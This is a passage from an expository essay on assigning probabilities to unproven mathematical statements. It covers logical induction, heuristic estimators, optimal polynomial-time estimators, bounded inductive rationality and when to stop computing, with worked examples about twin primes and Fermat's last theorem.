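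The theory gives stronger guarantees for finite claims. Let N be 2^(2^n), and let the nth sentence on a list be "a twin prime pair lies between N and 2N". For n = 3, the interval runs from 256 to 512 and contains the pair 269 and 271. For n = 100, N has about 4 × 10^29 digits, so nobody can search the interval. If every interval contains a pair, as the random model strongly suggests, then each sentence is a theorem, and the probability assigned to the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows. An agent can therefore become nearly sure of each new finite claim while its credence that there are infinitely many twin primes stays well below 1.

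### Hahn's four requirements

Logical induction came almost three years after the MIRI workshop, and it meets most of what Hahn's note asked for, with some conditions.

| Hahn's requirement | Logical induction |
|---|---|
| A program computes the credences and quickly approximates conditioning on an axiom | Computable and easy to condition, but extremely slow |
| The credences approach coherent limits in whatever order sentences arrive | Yes, though the order may affect the limits for independent sentences |
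| A sentence of length ℓ has a credence of at least 2^(−ℓ) unless logic rules it out | Only in the limit, and with an unknown constant |
| A known frequency of 90 per cent gives credences of about 0.9 | In the long run for pseudorandom lists that the axioms settle, but not in general |

The probability of φ conditional on an axiom ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. These conditional probabilities also form a logical inductor, for the original axioms with ψ added. Early prices may be so incoherent that the quotient exceeds 1. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the quotient is 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap the quotient at 1.

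The result for frequencies doesn't cover the example that Hahn used against Demski's prior. The axioms neither prove nor refute any of Christiano's statements φ(1), φ(2), and so on. If the agent conditions on exactly 90 per cent of the first 10^100 being true, its limiting credences in those statements must average 0.9 to be coherent. But its credence in φ(c), where c has a short description, can still be 0.5. A trader can't force this credence up to 0.9, because worlds where φ(c) is false always remain possible. The agent can even give 0.5 to every statement on the list with a short description, because there are far fewer of these than the 10^99 false statements.

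Logical induction therefore solves the frequency problem when the answers eventually become known. For statements that nobody will ever settle, credences still depend on something like a prior.

### What happens to certainty

Sawin and Demski's theorem applies to agents that become certain of every true Π1 sentence. It does not apply to logical inductors, because their credence in an independent sentence never approaches 0 or 1. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, "Peano arithmetic never leads to a contradiction" is a true Π1 sentence, but a logical inductor's credence in it settles below 1.

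The agent does get reliable credences in finite versions of such sentences. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let the nth sentence be "Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of up to f(n) symbols". If the axioms are consistent, the agent's credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Similarly, if a program never halts but the axioms can't prove this, the agent's credence on day n that it halts within f(n) steps approaches 0, although its credence that the program ever halts stays above 0.

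A program that treats every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction would also pass this test, but finding the contradiction in an inconsistent theory could take longer than the age of the universe. A logical inductor can do better. If a fast program lists theories that are all inconsistent, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is consistent approaches 0 as n grows, however long the contradictions take to find.

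### How slow is it?

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend their algorithm for practical use. To test one list of prices, the algorithm must calculate what the pool could gain under every combination of truth values. With 1,000 sentences there are 2^1000 combinations, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of price lists before it finds one that works.

The claim that prices run ahead of proofs compares them by day, but computing the prices for day n could take longer than finding the proof. However, the result holds however long the proofs are, so if their length grows much faster than the time needed to compute the prices, the prices do come first. This may not help much with theorems of ordinary difficulty.

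No program can compute in advance how long convergence will take. Suppose one could, so that for every sentence and every margin it gave a day after which the sentence's price, if the sentence is provable, stays within that margin of 1. We could then watch a sentence until either its proof appeared or its price was more than some margin below 1 after the day given for that margin. One of these must happen, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. We could therefore determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

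The results about the price of the nth sentence on day n are more useful to a finite reasoner than those about limiting prices, because they concern prices the agent has computed. But they too hold only after some unknown day.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm with Solomonoff's M. No computer can run M, but it resembles practical methods that combine many predictors and reward the accurate ones. The researchers suggest trying a smaller version of their own algorithm on a limited subject, with traders that run in constant or linear time and ordinary approximation methods for finding the prices. They leave open whether this would work well.

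### What does it promise today?

The logical induction criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. If we change every price on day 23 to 0, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from one bad day. The same holds if we change all the prices for the first 10^100 days. An agent could therefore assign arbitrary credences for its whole life and still count as the beginning of a logical inductor.

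A defender can answer that the algorithm is more constrained than the criterion, because it limits a trader's gains to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from the start. With a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144 for the tenth trader on the list but about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars for the hundredth. The hundredth trader might therefore gain from the same mistake for longer than any computer will run.

The agent's credences thus depend heavily on which traders come early in the list, and the theory doesn't fix the order. Choosing an order is like choosing a universal computer for M, and the choice will matter most in the early days, when the agent needs its credences. Someone who wants good credences about primes could put traders that use Hardy and Littlewood's formula near the top. This might work well, but the knowledge would then come from the designer.

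*Logical Induction* opens with the question of how much Zhang's theorem on bounded gaps should raise a person's credence in the twin prime conjecture. A logical inductor may assign the conjecture a higher probability after the theorem, but no result in the theory determines the size of the increase or guarantees one that day. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues also grant that how the credences change is "not very transparent". With Bayes' rule, a person can at least trace a new credence back to the old one and the evidence.

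Ten years after it first appeared, logical induction remains a standard reference for this problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces it after discussing programs such as FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. A version with limited computing resources must find the proof in time, and it can't act on a statement that is merely likely. The paper presents logical induction as one way for an agent to assign probabilities to such statements.

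An agent in that position also has to decide what to think about. Someone who cares about Goldbach's conjecture would want to spend computing time on sentences that might imply or refute it. The algorithm has no obvious way to do this. Each day it considers more traders and sentences, whether or not they bear on the question. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could direct the computing, using a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be related, but they call this idea purely speculative.

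## What can an agent do when its computing time is fixed?

A logical inductor's credences become reliable only after some unknown day, and an agent that must answer within the hour can't wait for that day. Mathematicians often give answers within an hour. For example, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is one billion. About one number in a billion is prime at that size, so a good estimate is 1,000, and a true count outside the range from 500 to 2,000 would be very surprising. Proving even those loose bounds may require a search that no computer could finish.

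### Independent until shown otherwise

Many quick estimates rest on one assumption, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, want to make exact. If an agent has estimates for two quantities X and Y and knows nothing about how they are related, it multiplies them:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

An agent with fixed computing time can estimate a probability by treating the events involved as independent, then revise the estimate if somebody points out a connection between them. Hardy and Littlewood's twin prime formula has this form. It starts by treating the primality of n and of n + 2 as independent, then corrects for small divisors, because whether a small prime divides n affects the chance that it divides n + 2.

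Fermat's last theorem gives a longer example. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, treating "is a sum of two fourth powers" and "is a fourth power" as independent gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists. The estimate then moves as arguments arrive:

- No solution has 6 as the larger of a and b. This lowers the chance to 2.3 per cent.
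- Dividing a solution by a common factor gives a smaller solution, so only numbers without a common factor matter. This lowers it to 1.4 per cent.
- Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range in question. This raises it to 1.7 per cent.
- Every fourth power leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5. This raises it to 2.2 per cent.

After a modest number of further checks, the chance that there is no solution reaches 99.99 per cent.

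For n = 3, the same method fails badly. It gives probability 1 to there being a solution, and predicts about three with a and b up to a million. In fact there are no solutions, though the method gave only about a 5 per cent chance of there being none in that range. This happens because a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

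The presumption of independence also improves on a conjecture by Leonhard Euler. In 1769 he proposed that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers, but the presumption predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

A probability of this kind accounts only for chance and assumes that nobody has missed a connection. The twin prime conjecture also gets probability 1, which an agent shouldn't use as its betting price. The agent needs a separate estimate of how often such arguments fail. Christiano and colleagues guess that they could find a convincing argument of this type for over 75 per cent of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia, but that figure doesn't measure how often the arguments are right.

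### From proof checkers to estimators

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a similar program, a *heuristic estimator*, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. It doesn't have to find the arguments itself.

For example, an agent might estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before calculating any of them, it expects each digit to average 4.5, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact answer.

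The estimator should have six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- A proof that a quantity is at least 0 can serve as an argument that keeps its estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
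- The estimate of a product is the product of the estimates unless some argument relates the two quantities.

The fourth and sixth properties are still informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "relates" precisely enough. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six properties.

They suggest Boolean circuits as a testing ground. A circuit combines input bits through gates such as AND and OR, and the task is to estimate how often it outputs 1 on random inputs. In their three-bit example, the last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates does. If every gate's inputs are independent, each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the estimate is

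3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47 per cent

The true figure is 2/8. The two AND gates share an input, so they agree more often than independent gates would. An argument that accounted for this correlation would improve the estimate.

*Cumulant propagation*, an estimator they built for circuits that add and multiply numbers, works in this way. The arguments list which correlations to track, and the estimator sets the rest to zero. It has every property on the list except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The average of XY is 0.9, the average of YZ is also 0.9, and nobody has calculated the average of XZ. Setting that to zero gives

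E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

The average of a square can't be negative, so the estimate of −1.2 must be wrong. Replacing it with 0 would discard the information behind it, and the simplest version of that fix breaks the rule for sums. A better guess for the missing average is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the total 0.42. But the same problem arises with correlations among larger groups of variables, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu know of no efficient way to fix it there.

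The rule for sums and respect for proofs are compatible. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an algorithm for Boolean circuits that satisfies both. The hard part is satisfying both while also making good use of the arguments.

### Errors that nobody can predict

The 2024 paper also requires that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. In the square-root example, the estimate is 90.5 after the first proof. Before seeing the second proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90.5 too, even though it turns out to be 90. If it expected a lower estimate, it should already have lowered its current one.

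A program can cheat to meet this requirement by recognising questions about its own future estimates and returning its current estimate. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that an outsider can check, in which the errors must average zero over a known collection of problems and show no correlation with certain simple predictors.

In this version, passing the accuracy test does conflict with avoiding obvious mistakes. One test problem is to estimate the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. The permanent is computed by choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for all possible choices. An estimator fitted by linear regression to three predictors passes the accuracy test, but it sometimes gives a negative estimate when every number in the table is positive. A more natural estimator avoids that mistake but fails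 the accuracy test. On another problem, finding an accurate estimator of the simplest (linear) kind is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a hard puzzle, which computer scientists think no fast program can do. Christiano and colleagues conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

The programme has since concentrated on neural networks, its intended application from the start. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate the frequency of catastrophic behaviour. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, reports that methods using a network's internal structure beat naive sampling. It also describes a conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", that such methods can always do at least as well as sampling. In *returning to arc*, the organisation's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet". The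 2022 problem is still the relevant one for an agent that wants to assign a probability to an open conjecture.

### What an estimator leaves to the agent

Ignoring the order of arguments protects an estimator from one of the tricks of Demski's troll, but not from someone who chooses which arguments to present. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, and each argument reveals one term. The estimate starts at the correct value, 0, but someone who reveals only the positive terms can push it to 500. Letting two opponents take turns doesn't always help. If a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, the sum is still 0, but the estimate rises by 1 each time the two sides reveal a term each.

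The estimators that Christiano, Neyman and Xu most want also don't learn from examples. If one term of a sum turns out to be 1 higher than expected, the estimate of the sum rises by 1, and the estimates of the other terms stay the same. But Christiano, Neyman and Xu agree that if searches for new twin primes kept failing, the failures should outweigh the argument from the random model. An agent therefore needs both an estimator and a way to learn from results.

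Logical inductors have the opposite weakness. They don't raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture when given Hardy and Littlewood's argument, although they may learn to give such arguments weight after enough predictions based on them have proved accurate.

### The best guess on average

Another way to judge a quick answer is to compare it with the answers of every other quick method. Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) begins with a car's number plate, 7614829. A friend says the number is composite and offers 10 to 1 against its being prime. It is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and a number of that size with none of those divisors has about a 24 per cent chance of being prime. (Kosoy rounds more coarsely and gets 22 per cent.) At those odds it is worth betting that the number is prime, although the bet loses because the number is 271 × 28,099.

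Kosoy scores an estimate by its squared distance from the statement's truth value, 1 if true and 0 if false, so lower scores are better. If 24 per cent of the numbers being tested are prime, always answering 0.24 gives an average score of about 0.18. Always answering 0.5 gives 0.25, and always answering 0 gives 0.24. The true frequency gets the lowest score, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

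Let k measure the size of the questions, and for each k choose a probability distribution over them. In the basic version, a program P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if its running time is at most a polynomial in k and, for every other such program Q,

average of (P − truth)² ≤ average of (Q − truth)² + ε(k)

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial.

The right credence depends heavily on the time limit. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a polynomial-time test for primes in 2002, so an optimal estimator for the number plates would give almost every large number a credence very close to 0 or 1. The 24 per cent suits only a person with a tighter limit. Kosoy's example of a question that stays uncertain uses *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone picks a random input and publishes the output. If one-way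 functions exist, then for a suitably chosen yes-or-no question about the input, no polynomial-time program does noticeably better than answering 1/2 every time.

Under suitable conditions, these estimates behave like probabilities. About 70 per cent of the questions with estimates near 0.7 have the answer yes. Estimates for mutually exclusive answers add. In one class of cases, Kosoy proves that estimates for independent answers multiply, so the presumption of independence is a theorem there.

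Finding an optimal estimator can take a lot of computation. Kosoy proves that if the program may carry a short string of stored advice, one version of an optimal estimator exists for every collection of questions, but the advice may be uncomputable. A more practical construction is available when a program can quickly generate questions together with their answers, as with the one-way function. This construction tries every program up to a certain length on a sample of those questions and uses the one with the lowest squared error. With a limit of 20 bits and Kosoy's sample size of 20^4, this takes over 300 billion runs.

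The definition of an optimal estimator is no use for a single famous conjecture. Suppose the twin prime conjecture is the only question. One program always answers 1 and another always answers 0, both instantly, and one of them makes no error. An optimal estimator must match that program, but an agent cannot tell from the theory which one it is. Kosoy uses the same idea to prove that some collections with one answer for each size have no optimal estimator unless a program can store advice.

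Placing the conjecture in a large collection doesn't help much either. If it is one of a trillion equally likely questions, the worst possible answer to it raises the average squared error by at most one part in a trillion. The agent would also have to choose the collection, and a different choice could give a different credence. Kosoy doubts that sentences such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" have a meaningful probability at all, since nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on them. (A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, is the sum of its smaller divisors.)

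### Choices instead of credences

An agent may be able to choose well without having a credence in every statement. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) judges an agent by its choices and the rewards it receives. Roughly, a rational agent tests each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that lead to the high rewards they predict.

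Suppose that each day an agent chooses between a sure payment of 4 and a ticket that pays 10 if a distant digit of π is odd. The digit is a new one each day, and someone computes it after the choice. Two hypotheses recommend the ticket, one predicting that it pays 5 on average and the other predicting 9. If about half the digits are odd, only the first prediction is accurate, and the agent learns to buy the ticket because 5 is more than 4. The agent can test a hypothesis infinitely often and still lose little, because tests on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on take up only 30 of the first billion days.

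This approach also suits an agent whose environment contains predictions of its own choices, such as a game in which other players try to anticipate it. Assuming logical omniscience leads to contradictions in such environments. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* for the strategies that such agents can settle on. A folk theorem is a type of result in game theory about which patterns of play can last.

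The agent learns by making repeated choices and seeing their payoffs. A single bet on the twin prime conjecture gives it no record to learn from, and the bet may never pay out.

| Approach | Cost | Guarantee | One famous conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic estimator | Low per estimate, but someone must supply the arguments | No known estimator has all six properties | Gives a figure today that ignores unnoticed connections |
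| Optimal polynomial-time estimator | Quick to run, sometimes impossible to find | Lowest average squared error among quick programs, for large questions | None |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Repeated tests of every efficient hypothesis | Follows hypotheses that keep their promises, in the long run | None without a series of similar choices |
| Logical induction | Extremely slow | No quick trader can profit without limit | A credence that settles at an unknown time |

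Heuristic estimation is the only one of these methods that helps much if an agent needs a credence in the twin prime conjecture within a few hours, but it has the weakest guarantee.

### When to stop thinking

Like the company with its primality test, an agent with a credence still has to decide whether to act on it or compute further. Suppose a bet wins 20 if a statement is true and loses 80 if it is false, and the agent's credence is 0.9. Taking the bet immediately is worth

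0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10

For a fee of 5, the agent can settle the question first and take the bet only if the statement is true. This is worth

0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13

So the agent should compute. The calculation removes an expected loss of 8, so it is worth any fee below that.

The value of the calculation depends on the credence q. Above 0.8, the agent would take the bet anyway, so settling the question saves an expected 80(1 − q). Below 0.8, it would refuse the bet, so settling the question gains an expected 20q. The value peaks at 16 when q is 0.8 and falls to 0.8 when q is 0.99. With a fee of 5, the agent should compute if q is between 0.25 and 0.9375.

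A less conclusive check with a smaller fee can be better still. Suppose that for a fee of 0.5 the agent can run a test that every true statement passes and half of the false ones fail. At a credence of 0.9, the statement has a 5 per cent chance of failing, in which case the agent refuses the bet. If it passes, the credence rises to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947, and the agent takes the bet. This plan is worth 18 − 4 − 0.5 = 13.5, compared with 13 for the full calculation. The full calculation is not worth its fee after a pass, because the credence is then above 0.9375.

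The average credence after the check is still 0.95 × 0.947 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.9, as the rule about unpredictable errors requires. The check is valuable because one of its possible results would change the agent's choice.

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality in 1971, as *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* recounts. "Type I" is perfect rationality, which ignores the resources used in thinking. "Type II" takes those resources into account as part of the decision. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Good called estimates made under a time limit "dynamic probabilities" in 1977.

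Deciding whether to compute also takes time, and so does deciding whether to make that decision, so an agent has to stop somewhere. Herbert Simon proposed that it deliberate until it finds a solution that meets a preset standard. Another approach, *bounded optimality*, leaves the problem to the designer, who looks for the program that performs best on the available machine. The agent then runs that program and doesn't need to justify each decision to stop.

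Even to use a simple rule, an agent must estimate roughly how much computing time a calculation will take and how likely it is to change the agent's choice. Logical induction doesn't provide the time estimate.

An agent cannot buy an answer to the twin prime conjecture, but it can pay to search for a new largest pair. In the earlier invented example, the agent's credence in the conjecture is 0.99, and if the conjecture is false, there is a 5 per cent chance that the pairs run out in the range searched. If the search is certain to succeed when the conjecture is true, it has a 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 chance of failing and saving the agent from a loss of 80. Even if the bet were sure to be settled one day, the search would be worth only 0.0005 × 80 = 0.04.
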